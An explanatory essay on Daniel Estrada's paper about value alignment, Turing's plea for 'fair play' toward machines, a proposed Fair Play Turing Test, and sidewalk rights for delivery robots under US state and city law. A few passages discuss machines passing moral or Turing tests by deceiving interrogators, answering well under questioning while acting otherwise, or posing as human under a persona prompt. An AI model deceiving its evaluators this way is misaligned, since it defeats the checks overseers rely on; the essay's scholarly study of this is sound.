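# Daniel Estrada on value alignment, fair play and the rights of service robots

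## What does Estrada's paper argue, and what does it mean by fair play?

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system act in line with human values and interests. Most work on it concerns how to train, test and constrain the machine. In *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2017), the philosopher Daniel Estrada argued that people must also change how they judge and treat machines. He took the idea from a 1947 lecture in which the mathematician Alan Turing asked for "fair play" for machines, and he used it to defend rights for delivery robots and other service robots, which do jobs for people. The six-page paper appeared in the 2018 proceedings of the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

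Estrada, then at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, had already written about Turing's phrase. His Illinois dissertation, *Rethinking machines* (2014), starts from it and argues that some machines are independent participants in social practices. He says in the blog post *Rethinking Machines part 1* (2014) that half of the thesis interprets what Turing meant. In 2017 he also defended rights for simple, existing robots because of the part they play in social life, whatever their inner states. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discussed this argument in *the social role defense of robot rights* (2017).

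### Value alignment and the imitation game

Estrada describes value alignment as a modest goal in one respect, because researchers who pursue it try to build a machine that conforms to the values people already have, which is presumably easier than deriving right action from first principles. Many of them also hold that even a small mismatch can grow quickly into a serious threat to human safety. It doesn't matter whether the machine has a mind. Estrada's example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which could endanger everyone even if it were a pure automaton. A machine could also be well aligned without being a moral agent.

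Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot pick it out after a few minutes. Most later readers treated the game as a test of intelligence, and most of them thought it a poor one because a machine might imitate a thinker without thinking.

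Estrada suggests treating the game as a condition of alignment instead. A machine that nobody can tell from a person has matched human behavior in conversation, so it is at least minimally aligned with the norms of conversation. He calls this "behavioral alignment". Value alignment is a special case of this, because moral behavior is one part of behavior in general, and some philosophers had already proposed a Moral Turing Test on that basis. The familiar objection that imitation is not thought is then much weaker, because alignment researchers never required machines to think. Estrada also thinks Turing had a reason for designing the test that most commentators have missed, and he finds it in Turing's 1947 lecture.

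### What Turing asked for in 1947

Turing gave the lecture to the London Mathematical Society, and the typescript in the King's College archive is titled *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (1947). The lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In *The Essential Turing*, his edition of Turing's papers, Copeland (2004) calls the lecture the earliest known public one to mention computer intelligence, though most of it is about memory, punched cards and programming.

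Turing asked only near the end whether machines must always remain what their builders first intended them to be. He said the intention at first was to treat them as slaves, giving them only jobs the user understood in detail. He then imagined a machine that could modify its own instructions and, after running for some time, might be doing very worthwhile calculations by methods nobody had foreseen. He compared it to a pupil who has learned much from his master and added much more by his own work, and he thought people would then have to regard the machine as intelligent. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, which would impress him far more than one that could beat an average chess player.

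He then raised an objection to his own argument, in a passage that Estrada quotes in full. In certain logical systems, no mechanical test can sort the provable formulas from the unprovable ones. A machine can produce proofs one after another, and if a formula has a proof, the machine will eventually find it. If the formula has none, the machine may search forever without answering, and no improvement to the program removes every such case. According to the objection, a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision about any given formula. It seems to follow that people can do something that machines cannot.

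(Estrada attributes the objection to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. What Turing describes is closer to a result of his own from 1936, which the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently: no general procedure can decide which formulas are provable. The argument works the same way with either.)

Turing answered that "fair play must be given to the machine." Suppose the machine answers the questions on which it would otherwise stay silent, and is occasionally wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out only a machine that always answers and is always right. A mathematician trying out new techniques makes mistakes too, and people readily overlook them and give him another chance. Turing suspected that the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy." He therefore concluded, in the lecture's best-known line, that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot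 also be intelligent." The theorems don't establish how much intelligence a machine might show once nobody expects it to be infallible.

The objector judges the two by different rules, requiring the machine to be right every time but allowing the mathematician as many attempts as he likes. The objector also assumes, without proof, that the mathematician would eventually find the answer. Turing pointed out this unproven assumption in 1950, in a sentence that Estrada cites with approval.

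Turing had a further reason for tolerating mistakes, which he gave more clearly in *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory* (1996), the journal reprint of a talk from about 1951. He called the danger of error "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to find an entirely new method, and added that the most reliable people do not usually find really new methods. If that is right, a judge who counts every mistake against a machine is penalizing it for something that comes with the intelligence he says he is looking for.

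The rest of Turing's 1947 plea is about education. He thought a mathematician's years of training were similar to putting instruction tables (his term for programs) into a machine. No man adds very much to the body of knowledge, he remarked, so we should not expect a machine to build up very many instruction tables on its own. This partly answers the complaint that a computer knows only what its programmers put there, because much the same is true of a mathematics graduate.

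Turing then restated the point, saying that the machine must have contact with human beings "in order that it may adapt itself to their standards." He recommended chess because each of the opponent's moves would automatically provide some of this contact.

The plea thus comes to three requests: forgive a machine's errors as readily as a person's, make allowance for training, and give the machine access to people. The first two are obligations on someone judging the machine's performance. People must meet the third beforehand, while the machine is still learning, and Estrada builds most on this request.

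### What Estrada adds

Estrada reads the whole passage as a protest against a double standard, in which people judge a machine's performance at a task more strictly than a person's. Other things being equal, that is unfair. One may object that other things are not equal, since machines are a different sort of thing from people. Estrada answers that Turing did not believe they were essentially different. Turing had shown in 1936 that a single "universal" machine could, with the right program, do the work of any other computing machine. If the brain is a machine that thinks, and a digital computer can do the work of any other machine, then a digital computer can think.

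Estrada calls this argument valid and sound. It is certainly valid, but its soundness depends on whether the brain is a computing machine, because Turing's proof covers only other computing machines. Roger Penrose, one of the opponents Estrada mentions, denies that the brain is one. Estrada's complaint about double standards does not need so strong a premise. An examiner who marks one candidate by a harsher standard should explain why, whether that candidate is a human or a machine.

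Estrada also says explicitly that holding a machine to an unfair standard does not show that the machine can think. He treats fair play as a rule about standards rather than a privilege of intelligent machines, so the paper can later apply it to any machine that does a job people also do, such as a delivery robot.

Estrada argues from the request for contact that people who expect a machine to learn their standards must give it access to their behavior and be willing to interact with it even if it is not intelligent. He concludes that alignment also requires constraints on how people evaluate and deal with machines. He describes this view as a "surprising inversion" of the usual approach and found it rare in an alignment literature overwhelmingly concerned with constraining the machine.

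The double standard and the need for contact are both in Turing's lecture. But Turing asked for fair play "when testing their I.Q.", and he said nothing about rights. A little earlier he had mentioned treating machines as slaves, but he asked whether this would always be necessary, not whether it was wrong. He also expected the machine to adapt to human standards, with people only having to give it the chance. Estrada goes some way beyond the lecture when he writes in his abstract of a need "to correct human behavior to accommodate our machines".

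Estrada does not quote another passage that would have helped his argument. Turing thought the "masters" of the new computer, the mathematicians who planned its programs, might refuse to let it take over their work. They would surround their work with mystery and make excuses, "couched in well chosen gibberish" in Copeland's text, whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. Turing called such a reaction "a very real danger". He was evidently thinking that day about human resistance to machines as well as what machines could do.

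The link from the lecture to the imitation game is harder to establish. Estrada holds that Turing designed the game to strip the human judge of his prejudices. He concedes that the phrase "fair play for machines" does not appear in the 1950 paper, and guesses that Turing left it out for fear of confusing a popular audience. There is some independent support for the connection. In a 1948 report, written between the lecture and the 1950 paper, Turing described a small imitation game using chess. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) counts the possibility that intelligent machines may make mistakes among the ideas behind that game's design. Turing was still concerned with fairness in 1950, when he noted that critics might find the odds "weighted too heavily against the machine", since a man who tried to pass as a computer would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

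Estrada misreads one detail of Turing's lecture. Turing accepts that a machine that always gives an answer will sometimes be wrong, and he asks the judge to forgive its mistakes. Estrada takes him to mean that it is strange to demand occasional mistakes from a machine as proof of intelligence, since nobody would demand them from a human mathematician. But nobody in the lecture demands mistakes, and Turing doesn't suggest adding errors to make the machine look more human, which is how Estrada seems to understand the wrong answers. On Estrada's reading, the judge only has to drop an odd extra requirement. Turing's point would have suited Estrada better, because it requires people to change by showing machines the leniency they already show each other.

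### Another principle with the same name

Political philosophers usually use "fair play" differently from Estrada, to mean that people who restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* credits the classic formulation to a 1955 essay by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. John Rawls developed the idea in 1964 under the name "duty of fair play", and philosophers have since used it to explain why citizens might have a duty to obey the law.

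In *The Principle of Fair Play*, Simmons reviews the conditions Rawls set for an obligation of fair play. There must be a mutually beneficial and just scheme of cooperation. Its advantages must depend on nearly everyone doing their part, which must involve some sacrifice, or at least some loss of liberty. It must also be possible to enjoy the benefits without contributing. A person who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme then owes his share of the work. Simmons, who doubts that all of these conditions are necessary, gives the example of a neighborhood that keeps up its water pressure by banning evening lawn watering. Someone who enjoys the pressure and waters his lawn in the evening anyway wrongs his neighbors, even if the pressure holds.

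He also distinguishes accepting a benefit from receiving one. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him cleverer and stronger, the man has received a benefit but hasn't accepted it. On Simmons's account, a person accepts a benefit only if they wanted it, made some effort to get it, or at least didn't try to avoid it.

Turing's fair play concerns which standard a judge should use, and it would bind even an examiner who had never gained anything from the machine. Hart and Rawls, by contrast, were writing about debts between people who cooperate. Estrada cites neither of them, and his paper contains no theory of what people owe robots in return for services.

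For the Hart–Rawls principle to create duties toward a robot, the robot would have to be one of those who have submitted to the scheme's rules and given something up. A delivery robot that waits for pedestrians behaves as the rules require, but it is much less clear that it gives anything up, since that seems to involve forgoing something it would otherwise have wanted or been free to do. A mutually beneficial scheme would also have to be good for the robot, so the robot would need interests of its own. As a full participant, it would have to accept benefits and carry burdens as other members do. Estrada himself thinks it implausible that service robots can suffer in a morally relevant way. If nothing can go well or badly for the robot, the duties are more naturally owed to the company that runs it, which pays for the slower deliveries and collects the fees.

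Even the company would struggle to show that pedestrians owe it anything under the principle of fair play. Robert Nozick objected that the principle lets people put others under obligations simply by giving them benefits. He imagined neighbors who set up a public entertainment system and assign everyone a day to run it, including a resident who sometimes enjoys the programs but never agreed to take part. Nozick thought the resident clearly owed them nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the principle reply that passive enjoyment does not make someone a participant, or that the benefit is too small to count. Either reply would also free a pedestrian from any obligation arising from delivery robots he never asked to have on his street.

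The word "participant" can be confusing here because Estrada had also applied it to machines in his dissertation. In *Rethinking Machines part 1*, a "machine participant" is an artifact whose function cannot be explained by its dependence on a human mind. This definition concerns what gives a machine its function, so a machine could meet it without accepting a benefit or bearing a burden in Rawls's sense.

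### The argument in outline

Estrada's argument, from alignment to the sidewalk, runs as follows.

1. Value alignment requires a machine to conform to human values. It does not require the machine to think or to be a moral agent.
2. Turing's plea for fair play asks people to judge a machine by the standards they apply to a person doing the same task. This does not depend on imitation, or on whether the machine is intelligent.
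3. The imitation game is best understood as a setting for such even-handed judgment. So understood, it becomes a "Fair Play Turing Test", distinct from tests that set a fixed benchmark, such as the Moral Turing Test.
4. Machines can adapt to human standards only if people give them access and judge them fairly. Alignment therefore constrains human behavior as well as the behavior of machines.
5. For service robots in public places, such as the delivery robots that San Francisco restricted in 2017, people should ask what standards govern the role, whoever fills it. Agency law, which covers those who act on another's behalf, offers a model for such standards and for rights that go with the role.
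6. Extending rights to service robots on this basis is fair, in the sense that it encourages an alignment of interests between humans and machines.

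## Is fair play a better test of a machine than imitation?

The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had already adapted the imitation game to morality in 2000, when they proposed the Moral Turing Test. The interrogator discusses moral questions with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell which is which. The test's supporters took passing as a sign of some degree of moral agency, just as readers of Turing had taken success in his game as a sign of intelligence.

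Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected this test in 2016. Their main objection, which Estrada quotes, is that its reliance on imitation "sets up an unbridgeable gulf between its method and its goal". A machine that passes may have learned only how moral people sound. Arnold and Scheutz thought a machine could pass by deceiving the interrogator, by giving acceptable answers that rest on bad reasoning, or by behaving no better than an ordinary person when it was capable of more. They preferred verification, in which engineers build a machine whose reasoning other people can inspect and use to predict what it will do. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object more simply that the test measures how well a machine talks about moral actions, while morality is mainly about performing them.

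Estrada replies that alignment researchers don't need the machine to be a moral agent, so even if imitation cannot establish agency, that doesn't give them a reason to discard the test. He also finds it odd that Arnold and Scheutz later worked on alignment without connecting that work to their criticism of the test.

This answers only part of the objection. Deception matters at least as much for alignment as for agency, because alignment researchers are trying to prevent machines from giving good moral answers under questioning and then doing something else. But Estrada doesn't base his case on the Moral Turing Test. He thinks Turing's idea of fair play supplies a different test that doesn't depend on imitation.

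### The benchmark and the Fair Play Turing Test

According to Estrada, most commentators believe that Turing's game sets a standard for intelligence, which a machine meets if a human judge cannot tell its performance from a person's. He calls this the benchmark interpretation. The Moral Turing Test is an example that uses moral conversation as the benchmark. Estrada also sees Turing's influence in the many claims that a program has matched human performance at translation or image recognition.

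In Estrada's alternative, the Fair Play Turing Test, a machine passes if it meets the standards people use to judge one another at the same task. Conversation matters in this test because people commonly treat someone who can hold one as intelligent, so they should extend the same courtesy to a machine. The test doesn't treat conversation as special proof of intelligence.

A machine passes a benchmark test by performing at a human level. To pass the fair play test, it must do so when judged by the standards people apply to each other, which Estrada considers a stronger result. The fair play test also rules out some kinds of questioning. People do not usually suspect each other of merely imitating thought, so raising that suspicion about a machine may already change the standard. Estrada also calls the hostile interrogation common in public Turing tests unfair, since an intelligent person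 would not do well under it either.

A machine can pass a test of imitation and fail a test of fair play, or the reverse. A machine that drove exactly like a careless teenager would pass for a human driver but fail a driving test. A chess program might beat a grandmaster under the ordinary rules with moves that no observer would mistake for a person's.

An invented example shows how a double standard works. A mathematician and a machine attempt the same 20 problems, and each solves 14, gets 4 wrong and leaves 2 blank.

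| Rule | Mathematician | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with at least 12 correct answers passes | Pass | Pass |
| The same, except that any wrong answer fails the machine | Pass | Fail |
| Any wrong answer fails anyone | Fail | Fail |

The machine and the mathematician perform identically, so when only the machine fails, the rule alone is responsible. Turing complained of this treatment in 1947. The machine could have passed by leaving its four wrong answers blank, without solving any more problems, while the mathematician can guess freely.

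A rule that fails anyone who makes a mistake is harsh, but it satisfies fair play because it applies equally to humans and machines. A rule that passes anyone who solves a single problem would satisfy it too. Fair play requires a consistent standard but doesn't determine how high it should be, so Estrada's test can only be as good as the human standard it uses.

### Applying the same standard in practice

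Researchers who compare people with language models face a practical version of Turing's complaint. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that such comparisons should distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can work out what a misinformed person will think. A model that has learned only to continue text may be unable to answer in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show that it has the ability. The survey also cites Andrew Lampinen's point that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither.

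Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for measuring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to grammar. A researcher might expect near-perfect accuracy from a neural network before crediting it with humanlike competence, yet dismiss people's mistakes as slips. To correct this, the researcher can either excuse some of the network's errors as slips too or count people's errors when both take the test under matched conditions. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use the broader term "anthropocentric bias", which also covers dismissing an ability because a machine exercises it in an unfamiliar way. *Agentic Large Language Models* also warns against the opposite mistake of inferring a general ability from one success.

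The human standard is sometimes wrong. Suppose a grader marks a machine's physics calculations against an answer key written by experts, and the key contains mistakes. If the grader treats the key as infallible, the machine can lose marks for correct answers.

Estrada's definition is harder to apply than it looks because, as Lampinen points out, giving a person and a model the same question may be unfair if only the person has had practice. Turing also asked judges to make allowance for training. Someone therefore has to decide which differences in preparation matter, and Estrada gives no rule for deciding.

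### Does going undetected bring imitation back?

Estrada insists that his test does not depend on imitation. But in his abstract he counts a machine as minimally aligned if it can "go undetected" while a person questions it, which sounds very much like imitation.

He could reply that hiding the machine is only a way to keep the judge impartial, as when a university removes students' names from exam scripts. This fits his remark that the game filters out human bias. But Turing's interrogator, unlike an examiner, has to guess who wrote the answers, and a machine can lose for reasons unrelated to the quality of its conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes a hypothetical machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds. The interrogator could expose it immediately by asking whether it was a machine.

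In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had people rate moral evaluations without knowing which came from humans and which from GPT-4. The raters generally preferred GPT-4's. When they then tried to identify the source, they did significantly better than chance, so GPT-4 failed the imitation test. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they seemed better than a person's. If so, GPT-4 failed the test because of a quality that an alignment researcher would want it to have.

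Machines can also win the guessing game without showing much about alignment. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a three-party experiment in which interrogators chatted with a person and a language model. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The model was told to adopt a human persona, and it did much worse without that instruction. Honesty about oneself is presumably a norm of conversation, and here the machine succeeded by pretending. Nobody was wronged, since the interrogators knew that one of the two was a machine, but successful pretense in a game is weak evidence that the machine will follow conversational norms elsewhere.

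Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, addressed the problem of instructions by giving ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human participants received and having it write its own role prompt. Each of 36 Finnish judges then put at least three written questions to the model and to another person, with no time limit. The researchers had predicted that the judges would spot the model, because Finnish is scarcer than English in training data and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. But 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, about what guessing would produce. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to detect the machine.

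The judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. On those questions, wrong identifications clearly outnumbered right ones. They did better when they looked for signs of a personal self or tested for known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen emphasize that the outcome depended partly on what the judges believed about people and machines.

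Results also vary with the conditions. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) removed the time limit from a three-player game with GPT-4, and only one participant misidentified the machine. Participants took more than five minutes on average, which suggests that short games elsewhere had favored the machines. *Who are you?* (2026) summarizes a much larger two-party game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. Temtsin's result is no guide to newer models, but time limits, prompts and judges affect the score, so anyone who treats "undetected" as a measure of alignment has to specify the test conditions.

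### Why did Turing hide the machine?

Turing's game was an odd way to examine machines if he wanted the examination to be fair. Like Estrada, Diane Proudfoot and Bernardo Gonçalves reject the idea that Turing was simply setting a level of behavior for machines to reach, but they explain the game's design differently than he does.

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, points out that the imitation game tests the interrogator, since the machine's success depends on how often the interrogator guesses wrong. Someone interested only in behavior could have given the machine problems to solve, without hiding it, adding a human rival or having it deceive anyone. Proudfoot explains this design with Turing's 1948 report, which calls intelligence an "emotional concept". Turing wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on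 "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself.

On this reading, intelligence is something like color. A thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Proudfoot's later *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’* (2022) similarly states that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no restriction on topic. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail. The words "in the actual world" exclude an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in an impossibly large table.

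For Proudfoot, the observer's response is part of what makes a machine intelligent, while Estrada worries about the observer's prejudices and wants to remove them. The two views can be combined to some extent, because Proudfoot needs normal conditions for judging and fair play could help define them. An interrogator who has already decided against machines is not a good judge. Proudfoot and Estrada differ more over why Turing thought machines could be intelligent. Estrada says it was because a universal computer can do the work of any other machine, including the brain. Proudfoot denies that Turing held a computational theory of mind. She cites a 1952 broadcast in which he said that people stop regarding something as thinking once they can see cause and effect at work in the brain.

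In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) doubts that Turing was proposing a definite experiment. In his 1950 paper, Turing has a machine imitate a woman, a man and another machine, and never specifies how many interrogators to use. Gonçalves compares this with the way physicists vary an imaginary case, such as picturing a stone falling from greater and greater heights until it is natural to think of the moon as falling too. Turing similarly varied the players until his readers could imagine a machine thinking.

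In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves traces the game to Turing's disputes with the physicist Douglas Hartree, the chemist Michael Polanyi and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had argued in 1949 that a real tortoise would soon find a mechanical one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". He expected comparison with the real animal to expose the fake, and Gonçalves thinks Turing added a human rival to his game in reply.

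This explains why the game includes a human rival, which fair play does not obviously explain. Gonçalves also reads the 1950 paper as a criticism of human-centered ideas about thinking, which is close in spirit to Estrada's view. But Turing wrote in the paper that the only really satisfactory support for his prediction would be to wait until the end of the century and do the experiment, so he apparently expected someone to play the game eventually. Estrada's reading is possible, though nothing in the 1950 paper requires it. His case for judging machines and people by the same standard doesn't depend on whether Turing designed the game for that purpose.

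### What human standards take for granted

Suppose we give up on detection and hold a machine to the human standard for a job. People wrote these standards for other people, so they left out what nobody needed to check. A driving examiner checks how a candidate brakes and uses the mirrors, but not whether the candidate wants to avoid dying in a crash. An accountancy exam can test only knowledge of tax law partly because most accountants are afraid of going to prison for fraud. A machine could meet either standard without these motives. It would pass the Fair Play Turing Test, but an alignment researcher would still know little about what it would do in situations the exam didn't cover.

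Estrada might answer that people do check each other's motives when the stakes are high. Banks ask for references, and governments investigate the people they trust with secrets, so a fair examiner could require something equivalent of a machine. The equivalent may look quite different, though, since the verification that Arnold and Scheutz wanted would open the machine's reasoning to inspection, which no employer can do with an accountant. This is a double standard if fair play means using the same procedure for people and machines, but it is fair if fair play means asking for the same assurance that the work will be done faithfully. The second interpretation seems better, because identical procedures can be unfair even in a grammar test, but it makes the Fair Play Turing Test much harder to apply.

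Estrada himself accepts that people may want different standards for machines and humans. For example, they might expect driverless vehicles to meet stricter safety rules than human drivers. He calls this a violation of fair play but says it isn't necessarily unethical and may need no correction. The violation shows only that more than one standard applies to the same task.

This is a sensible concession, since a software fault could affect every car in a fleet, while one driver's bad habits affect only one car. But it means finding a breach of fair play does not settle whether anyone has done wrong. In the invented example, failing only the machine for its errors might be reasonable if colleagues check the mathematician's answers before anyone relies on them and nobody checks the machine's. Anyone objecting to the different treatment would have to show that no such reason exists. The same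 applies to a rule that lets a human courier use the sidewalk but keeps a delivery robot off it.

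## Does a delivery robot have a right to use the sidewalk?

San Francisco nearly banned delivery robots from all its public sidewalks in 2017. Norman Yee, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, sponsored an ordinance that originally included the ban, which appears as crossed-out text in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Requiring a Permit for Testing of Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* (2017). The ban would have made each trip by a robot a misdemeanor, with up to six months in jail for the person responsible. The supervisors instead approved a permit system on December 5, according to *Delivery robots will need permits to roam San Francisco* (2017).

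San Francisco's permits for delivery robots covered only testing for research and development. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* lists limits of three robots per company and nine in the whole city. The ordinance also set a top speed of three miles an hour, made robots yield to pedestrians and bicycles, and required a human operator to stay within 30 feet. Wessling (2021) reports in *Toronto considers banning sidewalk robots* that no company had a permit until 2019.

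Estrada uses this case to ask whether the robots had a right to be on the sidewalk that a ban might infringe. Debates about robot rights had usually focused on whether a robot is a person, and most scholars thought that no robot was or soon would be. Estrada thinks people can answer the sidewalk question without deciding whether robots are people.

### The robot as a legal agent

A delivery robot needs little of a person's intelligence or moral understanding, so Estrada calls a comparison with human performance "at best mismatched, at worst insulting". He also rejects the more tempting comparison with service animals, because animals can suffer and they help disabled people reach places they otherwise couldn't, while a delivery robot helps a technology company serve its customers.

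Estrada prefers agency law, following Samir Chopra and Laurence White's 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. An agent acts on behalf of a principal and owes the principal loyalty, as a lawyer does to a client. In Estrada's view, an agent's right to operate depends on how faithfully it can represent the principal and on what the role involves. Lawmakers would then decide what anyone in a given role may do, whether human or machine. For example, they would decide what a campaign's representatives may say on social media, and the same rules would apply to bots and people.

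Estrada worries that tying rights to roles could make robots a lower class with a lesser set of rights. He compares this to a "3/5th compromise", after the clause in the US Constitution that counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a free one, and notes that agency law developed out of slavery and indentured servitude. He answers that a lawyer remains a full person while acting as a client's agent. Being a principal is also a role, with standards that lawmakers could spell out. A robot might become a principal for other robots, perhaps as their manager, and eventually a principal for itself, which would make it a full legal agent.

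This shows that agents can have full rights, but lawyers had their rights before they took on clients, while the robot would start with only the role. The history Estrada mentions is discouraging, because enslaved people could do business for their masters without gaining legal rights by it. The final step, in which the robot becomes its own principal, is also much bigger than the one before. A robot that managed other robots would still work for the company, so the company would remain the principal for all of them. To be its own principal, the robot would need purposes of its own, which managing a fleet wouldn't give it.

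### Does fair judgment lead to access?

Suppose a robot delivers dinners as promptly and carefully as a human courier. Fair play requires a judge to rate their work equally, but it doesn't follow that the robot may use the sidewalk, because people don't earn access to sidewalks by working well. The courier could use the sidewalk before she had the job, and she still can if she does the job badly. A chess club can likewise turn an adult away from an under-12 tournament without misjudging his chess.

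Estrada therefore needs another premise, perhaps that anything that does a job as well as a person may use the public spaces a person would use. He doesn't state or defend one. Agency law doesn't provide one either. An agent's authority comes from the principal, so a company can't authorize a robot to go where the city forbids the company to send machines. The courier doesn't need the company's authority to use the sidewalk, because she has her own right to be there as a member of the public.

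A robot ban could still be a double standard, depending on the reason for it. When a city bans mopeds from the sidewalk, couriers have to leave theirs on the street, and people don't usually consider this unfair to the mopeds. A ban based on a robot's weight, width or speed is the same kind of rule.

We can check for a double standard by imagining a person pushing an equally bulky cart at the same speed. If the city allows the cart but not the robot, it is objecting to the absence of a person and should explain why that matters. It may have a good reason, since a person can lift the cart over a curb or pull it aside for a wheelchair. San Francisco's 30-foot rule kept a person near enough to the robot to do this.

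Florida law favors delivery robots in one respect, and a courier on a scooter would have some grounds to call it a double standard. Florida Statutes' *Powers of local authorities* (2025) lets cities and counties decide whether to allow scooters and electric bicycles on sidewalks, but it allows delivery robots there statewide, subject to local safety rules.

### Virginia's robot pedestrians

Virginia was the first state to legalize sidewalk robots. The Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; operation on sidewalks and shared-use paths* (2017) gave a delivery device on a sidewalk "all the rights and duties of a pedestrian under the same circumstances". It gave the same rights and duties to a person riding a bicycle or scooter there. Virginia therefore treated the robot much like a scooter, requiring both to yield to any pedestrian and letting local governments ban either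 from designated sidewalks.

The 2017 act covered robots weighing less than 50 pounds, but the limit is now 500 pounds. The Code of Virginia section *Personal delivery devices*, which legislators revised in 2020, refers to a pedestrian's "rights and responsibilities" and requires operators to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance.

The philosopher David Gunkel cites the law as evidence that rights are not only for humans. Basbøll, in *The Virginia Incident*, replies that the law gives rights to the people and companies that operate the robots. Both use the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's scheme, in which one party's right always corresponds to another party's duty. For example, a pedestrian's right to cross on a green light corresponds to a driver's duty not to run them over.

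In August 2022, after a long argument on Twitter, Gunkel and Basbøll agreed on how to state their disagreement. Gunkel believes the device itself has a pedestrian's rights and responsibilities, so a driver can owe a duty to a robot, whereas Basbøll believes the driver owes that duty to the operator.

Suppose a robot enters a crosswalk on a walk signal and a turning car hits it. Or suppose it stops on a narrow sidewalk and blocks a wheelchair user.

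| Incident | Gunkel's reading | Basbøll's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits the robot | The robot has a right to cross, and the driver owes the robot a duty to stop | The operator has a right to send the robot across, and the driver owes the operator a duty to stop |
| The robot blocks the wheelchair user | The wheelchair user has a right to pass, and the robot owes the duty to make way | The wheelchair user has a right to pass, and the operator owes the duty to keep the robot out of the way |

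After the collision, the driver's insurer would probably pay the company for its robot on either reading. The wheelchair user has more reason to care who owes the duty to yield. Code of Virginia's *Use of roller skates and skateboards on sidewalks and shared-use paths* sets a civil penalty of up to $50 for failing to yield, and a robot has no money to pay it. In practice, the wheelchair user would have to pursue the operator, whose identity the robot must display.

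The wording gives Gunkel some support, because the legislators wrote "a person riding" for scooters but gave the robot's rights to the device itself. Basbøll answers that Virginia's code also mentions the rights of "a bicycle or the operator of a bicycle", and nobody concludes that bicycles have rights. He compares the robot to a plank that someone carries down the street. If the plank hits a passerby, the person carrying it has done wrong.

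The rest of the law fits Basbøll's reading better. It requires an identifiable operator with insurance, and it imposes criminal liability on anyone who uses a robot to commit a crime. A legislature could make a robot a legal person, as legislatures have done with corporations, but Virginia's law gives the robot no way to sue or to own anything. Basbøll predicts that a court would immediately dismiss a suit brought on behalf of a robot instead of its company.

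### The dispute over sidewalks in 2026

Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025) gives robots a pedestrian's rights and duties, but requires them to yield to pedestrians and not unreasonably interfere with them. Florida cities cannot ban the robots or limit their number, according to the Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables*. Cities can regulate safety, and Miami Today's *Miami Beach puts delivery robots on shorter leash* (2026) describes new local rules on visibility, monitoring and insurance.

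Coral Gables then set a speed limit of 7 miles an hour, required the robots to always yield, and limited their waits in public places between jobs to 30 minutes. Vice Mayor Rhonda Anderson said the robots blocked the sidewalk and didn't move aside for people with disabilities, which she considered a violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act.

Serve Robotics, which operates the robots, replied that they travel in the middle of the sidewalk to avoid car doors and people stepping in from the street. If a robot can't move aside quickly, it stops and a remote supervisor decides what to do. Anderson answered that stopping doesn't help a wheelchair user who then has to back up. The same rule can be unfair to people with different needs, because a wheelchair user may need the whole width of a sidewalk where two people on foot could squeeze past each other.

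Some state legislators wanted to give the companies more freedom. The Florida Senate's *CS for CS for CS for SB 1220* (2026) would have opened bicycle lanes and road shoulders to delivery robots and stopped cities from charging operating fees or restricting advertisements on the robots. The two chambers couldn't agree on a final text, and the bill died on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/CS/SB 1220* (2026). The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 437 (HB 606)* (2026), in force since May 29, treats a robot like a pedestrian or bicyclist, with some exceptions. It also replaced local governments' power to prohibit robots for public safety with a power to regulate them.

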